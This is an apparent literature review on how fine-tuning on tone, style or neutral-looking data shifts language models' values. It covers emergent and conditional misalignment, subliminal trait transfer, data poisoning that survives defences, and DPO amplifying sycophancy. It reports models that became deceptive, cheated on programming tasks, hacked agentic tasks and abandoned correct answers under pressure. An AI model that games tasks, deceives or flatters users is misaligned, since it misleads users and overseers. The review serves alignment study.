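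The bird effect was much weaker in open models. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, strengthened it in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by putting the name "Michael" before each request that received an outdated bird name. After training on 600 such examples, the model sounded nineteenth-century in 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions from Michael. When they added 20,000 requests from "James" or "Alice", answered with bird names still in use, the figure for Michael rose to 71.9%, while answers to other names stayed mostly modern. Their judge model was lenient, so both percentages are probably too high, but leniency can't explain the increase.

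Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that 600 examples with the same task and the same name don't show whether the old-fashioned character goes with the task or the name, and the modern examples supply the contrast. They didn't test tone, but their explanation suggests a risk for mixed datasets. A developer might train a model to answer personal messages warmly and technical ones plainly, as Shi and colleagues' adaptive tone does. The plain answers could then make any side effects of warmth stronger on personal messages, even if the average over all messages looks fine.

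### Behaviour that returns with the training context

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that misalignment can disappear on the standard test questions but return when a prompt resembles the training data. In one experiment, models trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. The researchers then asked the same questions but told the models to write the answer as a Python string, a piece of text in a program.

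They also repeated the control in which users had asked for insecure code, this time wrapping the test questions in phrases like those in the training requests, such as "I'm preparing materials for my class". The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Model | Usual questions | With a reminder of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
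| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users requested | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code that users requested | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |

The last two rows bear on the dispute about the original control. If a legitimate request fully explained the insecure code, bringing that request back should cause no misalignment. In GPT-4.1 it did cause misalignment, which suggests that this model had learned some harmful behaviour and tied it to phrases about teaching, much as the referee's reading would predict. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with the same phrases, so the wording of the test can't be the cause. In GPT-4o, the original interpretation holds up well.

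Conditional misalignment fits the similarity explanation because the harmful behavior returns on prompts close to the training data. But Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn "conditional personas" that appear only with certain cues. The most plausible account of the evidence so far seems to combine both explanations. The character implied by the training answers influences which behaviors spread, and these behaviors are more likely to appear on prompts that resemble the training prompts.

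The order of training matters too. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove almost all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues' results partly support this. Only a trace of misalignment remained when they trained a model on ordinary conversations after the insecure code, but a great deal remained when they mixed the two.

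For a developer training a style, the Python instruction is the most striking detail because it specified only the format of an answer, yet it brought back malicious views on unrelated subjects. Similarly, a model fine-tuned only on style could pass tests made up of short factual questions and still answer differently in long, personal conversations like the ones it was trained on.

### What would have to be true of a style

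Unlike a polite answer, insecure code harms the person who receives it, and most of the evidence suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Good advice did not cause misalignment in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Some versions of GPT-4o trained on harmless text written by people gave misaligned answers, but those versions had also become incoherent. When the researchers excluded incoherent models, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1%. There is therefore little reason to expect training on accurate, friendly answers to cause broad misalignment.

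However, the bird names show that harmless content isn't complete protection. A style can have a similar effect only if people who write in it are more likely than others to have the unwanted trait, at least in the text the model learned from. Outdated bird names are strong evidence that a text comes from a particular century. Warmth is weaker evidence of flattery, because honest friends are warm too. Profanity might reveal more about a speaker than warmth does.

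In the Bayesian picture, weak evidence can add up. If a warm reply is only 1% more likely to come from a flatterer than from an honest friend, 500 such replies raise the odds of a flatterer about 145-fold. This exaggerates the danger, because 500 similar replies amount to fewer than 500 independent pieces of evidence. A warm reply that corrects the user might be half as likely to come from a flatterer as from an honest friend, in which case one such reply would cancel about 70 of the others. This is a reason to take seriously Ibrahim and colleagues' untested proposal to include kind disagreement in the training data.

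The prompt must also contain no other explanation for the style. Context distillation meets this condition because the student model never sees the instruction that made the answers warm. Removing "be warm" is like removing the teacher's request for insecure code, since in both cases only the character giving the answer is left to explain it. The developer wants the Assistant to become a warm character, but risks also giving it other traits that such characters have.

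Marks and colleagues apply similar reasoning to emotional tone. They warn that training an assistant to seem emotionless could backfire, because the model may represent the Assistant as having feelings and hiding them. A flat, neutral manner would then be evidence of dishonesty. They report no experiment that tests this prediction.

If a style does carry unwanted traits, the standard misalignment questions may miss them. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on programming tasks, and these models scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but had become more deceptive. For example, they confidently answered questions that required tools they didn't have. A warm model would be more likely to become flattering than malicious, so a developer should look for agreement with false claims instead of plans to seize power. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models changed in roughly that way, which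 is consistent with the persona explanation, although the researchers didn't design the experiment to test it.

Finally, any effect has to be larger than what unusual but harmless training would cause. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, and separately on answers with scatological themes. The first model gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and the second 4.5%. They treat these rates as a baseline for harmless changes in training data. A persona may explain these results too, since odd tastes may suggest an odd character. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training a Qwen model on unpopular tastes shifted it internally in a similar direction to training it on bad medical advice, with a cosine of 0.80.

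The scoring method adds more uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judge models and different rules for borderline scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A rate of 5% for a style-only fine-tune would fall inside that range.

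## Swearing and Trump-style rewriting: tone changes that shift values

Two researchers each had a language model rewrite harmless text, one with swearing and the other in the style of Donald Trump's tweets, then trained another model on the result. In both cases, the trained model's opinions seemed to change along with its tone. These experiments are closer to style-only fine-tuning than training on insecure code is, but both are small and informal, and tone can distort their measurements of values.

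### Encyclopedic answers with swearing

For *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, J. Hunter (2025) first had the model that would later be trained write plain answers to "tell me about" requests on randomly chosen Wikipedia article titles. The AI assistant in Google Colab then rewrote these answers with frequent swearing, under instructions to keep the facts and the helpfulness the same.

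The rewrites were uneven, so J. Hunter had the Colab assistant and another model, gpt-oss-120b, check them for anything worse than profanity, such as hostility to the reader, invented claims or contempt for an ethnic group. About 2,000 rewrites passed both checks. Hunter read 30 of these and found them satisfactory. Of the two automatic checks, only the one by gpt-oss-120b was independent, because the Colab assistant had written the rewrites.

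J. Hunter trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the profane answers and another on the plain ones, then asked both models the open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had used. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and Hunter read the 75 lowest-scoring ones. Ten were clearly malicious, and two were selfish but not malicious. The model trained on plain answers seems to have given no malicious answers.

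Training on profanity produced some bad behaviour, but 63 of the 75 answers the judge rated worst were neither malicious nor selfish. The 75 were the worst of a larger set, so ten in 75 is not a misalignment rate. The sorting was largely one person's judgement, although family members checked ten of the ratings.

In one of the nastier answers, the model responded to the offer of a wish by asking for help tracking down a woman who had left, whatever it took. Many other answers were only rude. When a user said they were bored, the model swore at them and then asked what was wrong so that it could help. As hypothetical ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies, such as a global minimum wage and extreme redistribution of wealth, and justified them by their benefits. J. Hunter concluded that all the answers were consistent with "being the type of person who swears a lot". This fits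 the persona explanation of Wang and colleagues, though the character is closer to an unpleasant human than to the cartoonish villain produced by training on insecure code.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned only to swear, and its aggression followed from the swear words it had already written. In human writing, the text after a swear word is often angry. J. Hunter proposed testing this by letting the original model finish the profane model's answers from the first swear word onwards. If the original model became equally aggressive, there would be little need to suppose that training had changed the profane model's values.

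J. Hunter also found that commercial models gave misaligned answers when told to swear, without any fine-tuning. Some of the side effect may therefore come from the instruction itself.

The control also has a weakness. It trained Llama on answers in Llama's own prose, which should change Llama very little, whereas another model had rewritten the profane answers. The comparison would have been fairer if the Colab assistant had rewritten the same answers politely.

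### Judges that confuse tone with substance

J. Hunter's first judge followed Betley and colleagues' method. In a trial on 200 answers, it gave low scores to profane answers that Hunter considered harmless. For example, it gave 10 out of 100 to a foul-mouthed description of the Svalbard seed vault written for a bored user.

J. Hunter switched to another judge model and told it to rate substance and not to treat profanity as misalignment. A check on 500 texts (plain answers, accepted rewrites and rejected rewrites) showed that the bias was smaller but still present. It was weakest when swear words were the only difference and stronger when the whole answer was gruff or sassy. The rude reply to the bored user still scored 0, as did a harmless wish for an FBI file about the rock band the Doors. The request to track down the woman also scored 0, so the score didn't distinguish rudeness from a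 threat to someone's safety.

Paired rewrites make it possible to estimate this bias. Let $a_i$ be a plain answer, $b_i$ the same answer rewritten in the new style, and $s$ the judge's score. Over $n$ pairs, the average penalty for style is

$$\text{penalty}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s(a_i)-s(b_i)\big)$$

As an invented example, suppose the plain versions average 95 and the profane versions 80, a penalty of 15 points. If the control model averages 95 on the test questions and the profane model 65, about half of the 30-point gap is probably due to the profane language itself. This correction is rough, and it would probably be too small for J. Hunter's experiment, because the trained model's answers were often gruff as well as profane.

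Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that linguistic style can affect how consistent a judge's safety ratings are, and that different judges often disagree about the same output. Judges were more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on bad financial advice. They may make the opposite error when the style is warm or polished.

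### Wallace rewritten as Trump

The Trump-style experiment used 848 excerpts from *Evolution*, an essay by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each excerpt to sound like a Trump tweet, then rated the political slant of the rewrites. It rated almost all of them neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing.

The researcher fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rewrites, on an even mix of rewrites and original excerpts, and apparently on the originals alone, then gave each model the Political Compass test ten times. This questionnaire places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

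The Trump-style model scored significantly more authoritarian than the original GPT-4.1. So did the model trained on the mixture, though by less. The content of an essay on evolution seems unlikely to have caused this, so the voice probably did.

Training a model to write like Trump may mainly teach it to imitate one very famous politician, much as the innocuous biographical facts in *Weird Generalization* taught a model to imitate Hitler. An instruction such as "be warm" doesn't identify anyone, so the result is decent evidence that training on style alone can change a model's values, but much weaker evidence about ordinary styles. Rewriting the same excerpts in the voice of a brash celebrity with no known politics would help show how much of the effect depends on Trump himself.

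One commenter asked how the experiment differed from subliminal learning, since GPT-4o-mini had to act like Trump to write the data and might have passed on more than the visible style. The commenter suggested repeating the experiment with models from different families, such as GPT and Qwen. GPT-4o-mini also judged whether its own rewrites were political, so the check could have missed a slant that the model didn't detect while writing.

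The ten repetitions all test the same trained model, so they show how much its answers vary from test to test but not whether a second training run would give the same results. Variation between training runs was a serious problem in the refusal experiments.

The mixture is hard to interpret because Wallace's Victorian prose might itself shift GPT-4.1's social views. The model began to answer like someone from the nineteenth century after training on old bird names. The best comparison for the Trump-style model is therefore a model trained on the original excerpts, rather than GPT-4.1 before any fine-tuning.

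### Other reasons a political score might move

Fine-tuning can change political test scores even when nobody intends it to. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) examined models trained on eight datasets for tasks such as classification and summarisation. Fine-tuning had a significant effect on the scores, even with training methods that change very few of a model's parameters, and so did the wording of the prompt.

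In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from coastal US states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative, but the two changed in similar ways, and both showed more support for gun rights and abortion.

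The original Qwen model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, while both trained models occasionally gave it 1. When asked to explain the 1, the southern model sometimes defended it and sometimes said it should have answered 9. Terry suggests that the trained models may have learned to voice opinions, which the original usually denied having, and that some of the change may be noise.

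Noise can also look like a change in a particular direction. A model that starts at 9 out of 9 can only go down, and one that starts near the libertarian end of a scale will seem more authoritarian if its answers become more random. If GPT-4.1 started near the libertarian end, some of the Trump effect could be noise.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 moved to the right politically after training on economics answers meant to be balanced. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that balanced economics still has right-wing associations, but a general drift towards the middle would look much the same.

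The Trump experiment's author suggested that a link between style and politics might help explain why chatbots tend to express left-wing views. In one version of this idea, educated people online tend to lean left, so a model trained to write like them also picks up their opinions. A critic objected that a helpful, direct and knowledgeable writer would more naturally be apolitical and open to persuasion, and blamed the lean on companies' efforts to stop their models from sounding right-wing. Neither offered an experiment to decide between these explanations.

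### Accurate advice in a wellness voice

Graham and colleagues ran the closest later test of restyling. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 100 food safety questions in three ways: accurately, accurately but in the voice of "a polished wellness publication", and with pseudoscience. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers. Because the two models come from different families, Claude was less likely to pass a hidden trait to GPT-4.1.

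A judge scored answers on other subjects from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). The table shows the original model's score and the change after each kind of training.

| Subject of the question | Original score | Accurate, plain | Accurate, wellness voice | Pseudoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science | 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.19 | +0.53 | +0.71 |
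| Unrelated questions (negative control) | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The wellness voice seems to have made the model much more credulous, even though the facts in its training data were sound. But the credulity score also rose by 0.27 on the negative control, whose questions were supposed to have no bearing on credulity, so the judge was probably scoring the wellness voice itself to some extent. In the economics experiments, answers to a control question about whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious barely changed. The score rose no more on science questions than on the control, but it rose 0.21 points more on health questions, which is better evidence of a real change.

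Graham and colleagues also measured how firmly models push back against dangerous delusions. The score fell from 0.74 for GPT-4.1 to 0.58 for the wellness-voice model and 0.10 for the pseudoscience model. When a user blamed a 5G phone tower for intrusive thoughts, GPT-4.1 firmly corrected the mistake, while the wellness-voice model said it was "completely understandable that you'd want to take decisive action". The replies differ in substance as well as tone, and the second resembles the warm models' agreement with false beliefs.

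The wellness voice also involved more than tone, because Graham and colleagues asked for answers that framed food as pure or compromised, which is already a way of thinking about health. Someone who frames food this way reveals something about their outlook, even if they state only true facts.

Their economics experiments also separated style from opinion. They trained models on 200 right-leaning or left-leaning answers in dry academic prose, then repeated the training with the same content in ordinary chatbot style. The models' views on unrelated subjects shifted in the same directions both times, but less with the chatbot style. The style therefore affected how far the opinions spread to other subjects, even though it wasn't their source.

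Judges from three other companies gave almost the same results on the main political tests, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The judges could share a bias, but multiple-choice questions that needed no judge showed the same pattern. The shifts were smaller on Gemma-3-12B, an open model. As in the Trump experiment, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data was a partial remedy. It reduced the left-leaning model's shift by about half and the right-leaning model's by more.

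Graham and colleagues also tried putting an economist persona in the system prompt without any training. The persona strongly changed the tone and sometimes raised the scores, but it changed the underlying views less coherently than fine-tuning did.

### Tastes, dialect and unfamiliar styles

Training on tastes can have similar effects, although taste is closer to content than tone is. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 100 answers that favoured country music and didn't mention parties or policies. On leading questions designed to draw out hard-right views, the trained model scored 0.65 out of 1 for extremity, compared with 0.09 for the original. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) found that a model trained only on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues later used a dataset of this kind as their baseline for harmless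 training.

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* tested training on harmless scatological answers. The trained model gave worse answers than its control, but the experimenter noted that the scatological data started with a much higher loss, as unfamiliar text tends to, and a higher loss generally means larger changes to the weights. An unfamiliar style can therefore change the weights more than a familiar one, even with the same number of examples. This could also have affected the swearing and Trump experiments, and might explain why ordinary chatbot style had a weaker effect in the economics models.

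To separate the effect of what a style implies from the effect of its unfamiliarity, a researcher needs a style that is equally unusual but has no link to bad behaviour. J. Hunter came close to such a test by training a model on answers about random Wikipedia topics in African American Vernacular English, a dialect that chatbots rarely use by default. A later draft, *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, lists this model among the aligned ones. If that holds up, an unusual way of speaking isn't enough to cause misalignment, and the associations of swearing matter more. The model may still have changed in other ways. In *Megasilverfist's Shortform*, Hunter planned to check whether training on the dialect would also change a model's cultural tastes, such as the films it recommended, but the later draft doesn't report that test.

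The same draft compares the internal directions associated with misalignment in several models. The direction for swearing had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the one for openly malicious answers and −0.24 with the one for bad medical advice. This suggests that training on swearing and training on bad medical advice affect a model differently, as the models' answers also suggested. But J. Hunter trained both the swearing and the malicious models, while other groups trained the medical ones, so some of the similarity between the first two may come from a shared training method.

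A commenter also warned that training runs can differ a lot when only the random seed changes. J. Hunter replied that medical models from two separate groups had nearly identical directions, with a cosine of 0.85. That eases the concern for the medical models, but J. Hunter trained the swearing model only once.

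## Traits that pass from teacher to student through neutral-looking data

A model that learns warmth from another model's answers may also learn its other traits. The cold control in the warmth study accounts for traits that GPT-4o, the teacher, always has, but not for traits that appear only when its prompt asks for warmth. If that prompt also makes the teacher slightly more likely to agree, the students might learn that tendency even from answers where no reader could detect it.

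### Number sequences from a cat lover

Experiments on subliminal learning show that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through data that looks unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and later published the work in *Nature*. They put an instruction such as "You love owls" in a teacher model's system prompt and had the model continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest without the system prompt. The student often came to prefer owls. They also found that a misaligned teacher could pass on its misalignment through numbers, code or written reasoning.

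Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Both figures come from the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in that setup, so 87% is close to a worst case.

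That result is awkward for developers, because limiting how much a model can change is a standard way to limit side effects. Penalizing large weight changes and adding more number sequences also strengthened the transfer. Feng and colleagues suspect that a constrained student has to find one simple change that fits all the data, and that a love of cats is such a change. Cao and colleagues found that LoRA weakened refusals less than full training did, so a developer who chooses LoRA to preserve refusals may increase the transfer of traits.

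The effect is not reliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a prompted preference passed through numbers in only one of four models, and that a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans", did not pass. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more complicated behaviour transferred, including better letter counting and a tendency to hack in agentic tasks, but the results depended on the exact setup. Simple tests can also miss a transfer. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models named "Qwen", the name of the model, as their favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal in their stories.

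### Why a shared starting point matters

Transfer through numbers is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same weights, and a short gradient argument explains why. Suppose training changes the teacher's weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on the model's outputs for unrelated prompts, such as requests for numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Comparing this step with the teacher's change gives

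$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change. It points partly towards it whenever that change affected the numbers at all.

An invented model with two weights illustrates how a trait can pass through neutral-looking data. Its preference for cats is twice the first weight plus the second, and its score for writing a certain number is the first weight minus the second. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises the weights by 2 and 1, which raises the preference by 5 and also raises the number score by 1. A student that calculates both scores the same way is then trained only to match the teacher's number score, using the smallest weight changes that work, +0.5 and −0.5. Its preference for cats rises by 0.5, a tenth of the teacher's gain, although its training data contained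 no cats. If the student's number score were instead the second weight minus the first, the same training would lower its preference for cats by 0.5.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that the effect weakens when the student sees only a few of the teacher's unrelated outputs. The guarantee also covers only the first step, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) provides some evidence for later steps, from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned only to match extra outputs of the teacher that had no assigned meaning, yet it recognised 55% of digits, where guessing would give about 10%. The gradients for the two tasks pointed in compatible directions on 78% of steps, though the average cosine was below 0.01, so very slight alignment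 seems to be enough if it persists.

### Context distillation starts from the same model

Context distillation from the same model exactly meets the condition of a shared starting point, because only the teacher's prompt differs. The gradient argument doesn't directly cover this case, since $\Delta$ is zero. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is context distillation on questions unrelated to the prompt.

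Hu and colleagues also show that the prompt measurably affects the numbers. They had Qwen2.5-7B write number sequences under prompts about loving an animal, then measured how well the same model predicted them. Its average loss was 0.516 with the default prompt and 0.410 with the original animal prompts. They then searched for the prompt that best predicted each dataset, and 18 of the 20 prompts they recovered named the right animal. The search sometimes identified the animal even from data that had not changed the student's preference, so an unchanged student doesn't prove that the data contain no trace of the prompt.

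A prompt can enter the weights this way because its effect is often simple. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that adding a single vector to a model's hidden states reproduces much of the effect of a prompt such as "You love cats". Students trained on the teacher's numbers shifted in a similar direction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

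In another experiment, the teacher wrote numbers with a vector for a concise, pirate or Shakespearean style in place of the prompt. Students trained on these numbers could pick up the style. Gen-Z slang and baby talk did not transfer, but their vectors had barely changed the teacher's own writing.

This gives a concrete reason to worry about "be warm". If the instruction makes the teacher both friendlier in tone and quicker to agree, the student may learn both traits from any text the teacher writes, including advice about bread. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues measured only whether the intended trait passed to the student, so it is a guess that the other would pass too.

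Choosing a teacher from another model family gives only partial protection. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to poison data in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing numbers. The preference passed to students from other families and survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. Feng and colleagues note that later work found faint traces of the preference in such answers, which people and judge models can often spot. Ordinary prose can apparently carry a trait in its meaning as well as in patterns that only a closely related model picks up, and changing the family mainly blocks transfer through those patterns. The use of Claude to write training data for GPT-4.1 in the wellness-voice experiment is therefore somewhat less reassuring.

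### Preference pairs that made OLMo give in more often

A more realistic example comes from OLMo 3, whose developers publish versions of the model from each stage of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked the model multiple-choice questions, then challenged its answers with one of 11 messages, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The test used 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, so any switch to another option was an error. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo abandoned 12% of its correct answers after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO).

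DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Training therefore reinforces whatever distinguishes the two answers, whether or not the developer intended it.

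In nearly half of OLMo's 260,000 preference pairs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The difference was meant to teach OLMo to write better answers, but the larger model also gave in to pushback more often, 13.6% of the time compared with 0.6%. After training, OLMo gave in more often than either Qwen model, which suggests that DPO amplified the difference between them instead of training OLMo to match one of them.

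The pairs look neutral. Only 4% contain more than one exchange, and only 11 pairs include a user correcting a fact. Both answers in those 11 pairs do what the user asks. A judge model found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the data did not reward agreement in general either.

### Sycophancy or size?

Blank, Ying and colleagues predict the student's sycophancy rate, or how often it gives in, from a log-ratio. They divide the chosen teacher's own rate by the rejected teacher's and take the natural logarithm, so rates of 13.6% and 0.6% give ln(13.6/0.6) = 3.1. The formula follows from DPO. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for an answer. The researchers approximated this with the ratio of the models'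 sycophancy rates. They trained OLMo with 15 pairs of teachers, and the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2=0.76$).

The table shows six of the students, calculated from the full results. The starting rate was 12.5%.

| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Log-ratio | Student gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | +3.1 | 38.1% |
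| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |

Swapping the labels on the original Qwen pair, with the same questions and answers, cut the student's rate from 38.1% (35% in the paper's main text) to 0.6%. This is strong evidence that the contrast between the teachers caused the change. The evidence that the relevant contrast was sycophancy is weaker, because the more sycophantic teacher was usually also the larger one. The two OLMo-2 rows support sycophancy as the explanation, since the smaller model gave in more and the student followed it. The last two rows support size, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen gave in slightly less than the 4-billion-parameter one,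 yet choosing its answers doubled the student's rate.

The smallest Qwen's low score also depends on the wording of the test. When the user named a specific wrong option, as in "But isn't the answer B?", it gave in 59% of the time and the large Qwen 54%. OLMo gave in to such messages 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after. DPO made OLMo more likely to change its answer under vague pressure, but could hardly have raised its rate of accepting specific false suggestions, which was already near 100%. A developer who tested only one wording would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

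Swapping the labels does not solve the problem. The resulting student's accuracy on the full MMLU exam fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it gave rambling answers that ran out of space before it chose an option.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other methods that learn from chosen and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did. This suggests somewhat less risk for context distillation and for SFT on rewritten answers, which don't use rejected answers. The risk is greater in the character training of Maiya and colleagues, who taught smaller models to prefer a larger teacher's in-character answers to their own. That method could teach a student every difference between the two models along with the persona. If one model wrote both answers, one with the style instruction and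 one without, the only differences left would be those the instruction causes.

### Why deleting examples did not help

The sycophancy seems to come from a slight tendency across most of the data rather than from a few bad pairs that could be deleted. The researchers ranked the pairs by how closely each one's effect on OLMo's hidden states matched the change they wanted to prevent. Removing the top 60,000 didn't reduce sycophancy, although the ranking method's inventors had cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by removing 30,000. About 75,000 random pairs from the Qwen half were enough to produce the full effect.

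Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues offer a way to measure such a tendency in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026). Their method, logit-linear selection, scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much an instruction $c$ changes its probability:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\log p(y\mid c,x)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

A preference pair's score is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Suppose the instruction $c$ is "yield to the user" and the prompt $x$ asks how to store bread. Adding the instruction raises the probability of the chosen answer from 0.0100 to 0.0110 and lowers that of the rejected answer from 0.0100 to 0.0099. The answers' scores are ln 1.1 = 0.095 and ln 0.99 = −0.010, so the pair's score is 0.105. Nobody would see deference in an answer about bread, but the scores of 100 such pairs add up to 10.5. Each answer's score is the logarithm of its probability with the instruction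 divided by its probability without it, the same kind of ratio as in the Bayesian picture of insecure code.

Training a student on the highest-scoring pairs makes it behave partly as if it had the instruction in its prompt. In one experiment, the instruction was to reply in Spanish, and the student did so even though the selected data contained no Spanish. The selected data also worked on models from other families. Hu and colleagues used the method to pick subsets of a real preference dataset, and training on those subsets made models sycophantic.

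Syla and Li (2026) explain this with an approximation in their notes on a lecture by Abhishek Shetty, one of the method's inventors. They represent each instruction as one vector and each prompt with its answer as another, and treat the answer's log-probability as the inner product of the two. Under this approximation, each training example pushes the model slightly towards or away from behaving as instructed, and these pushes add up during fine-tuning. They also assume that different models share roughly the same vectors for prompts and answers, which would explain transfer between model families.

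On OLMo's Qwen pairs, however, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than training on a random 25,000. If most pairs push the model in the same direction, picking the strongest adds little. The wording of the instruction also matters. "You yield to social pressure", followed by an explanation, raised the share of correct answers the model abandoned by 16 points, while "You are extremely sycophantic", with a longer description, raised it by only 0.8. A score based on the second prompt would probably have missed the behaviour.

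A style-only dataset is likely to resemble the Qwen pairs, because one teacher writes all of it under one instruction. If the instruction also makes the teacher more agreeable, most of the examples may show some of that agreeableness, and deleting the few hundred most agreeable ones would not help.

### Does preference training cause sycophancy in general?

Zehr and co-authors, who trace most sycophancy to earlier stages of training, also tested OLMo 3. After supervised fine-tuning, the model already gave in to rebuttals 60.5% of the time on their test, and DPO raised that rate by only 3.3 points.

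The two tests apply different amounts of pressure. Zehr and co-authors challenged answers about mathematics and medicine with four levels of rebuttal, and the strongest rebuttals cited sources. A model that already gives in to most strong rebuttals has less room to get worse, but a mild "Are you sure?" can still reveal a change. In both studies, Tülu 3 gave in slightly less after its original preference training, which used pairs that a judge had selected from many models' answers. When Blank, Ying and colleagues replaced that data with Qwen pairs, the rate at which Tülu 3 gave in rose from 11% to 27%.

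Most likely, preference training can add a good deal of one kind of sycophancy when the chosen and rejected responses come from very different teachers, but it is not the main source of sycophancy in general.

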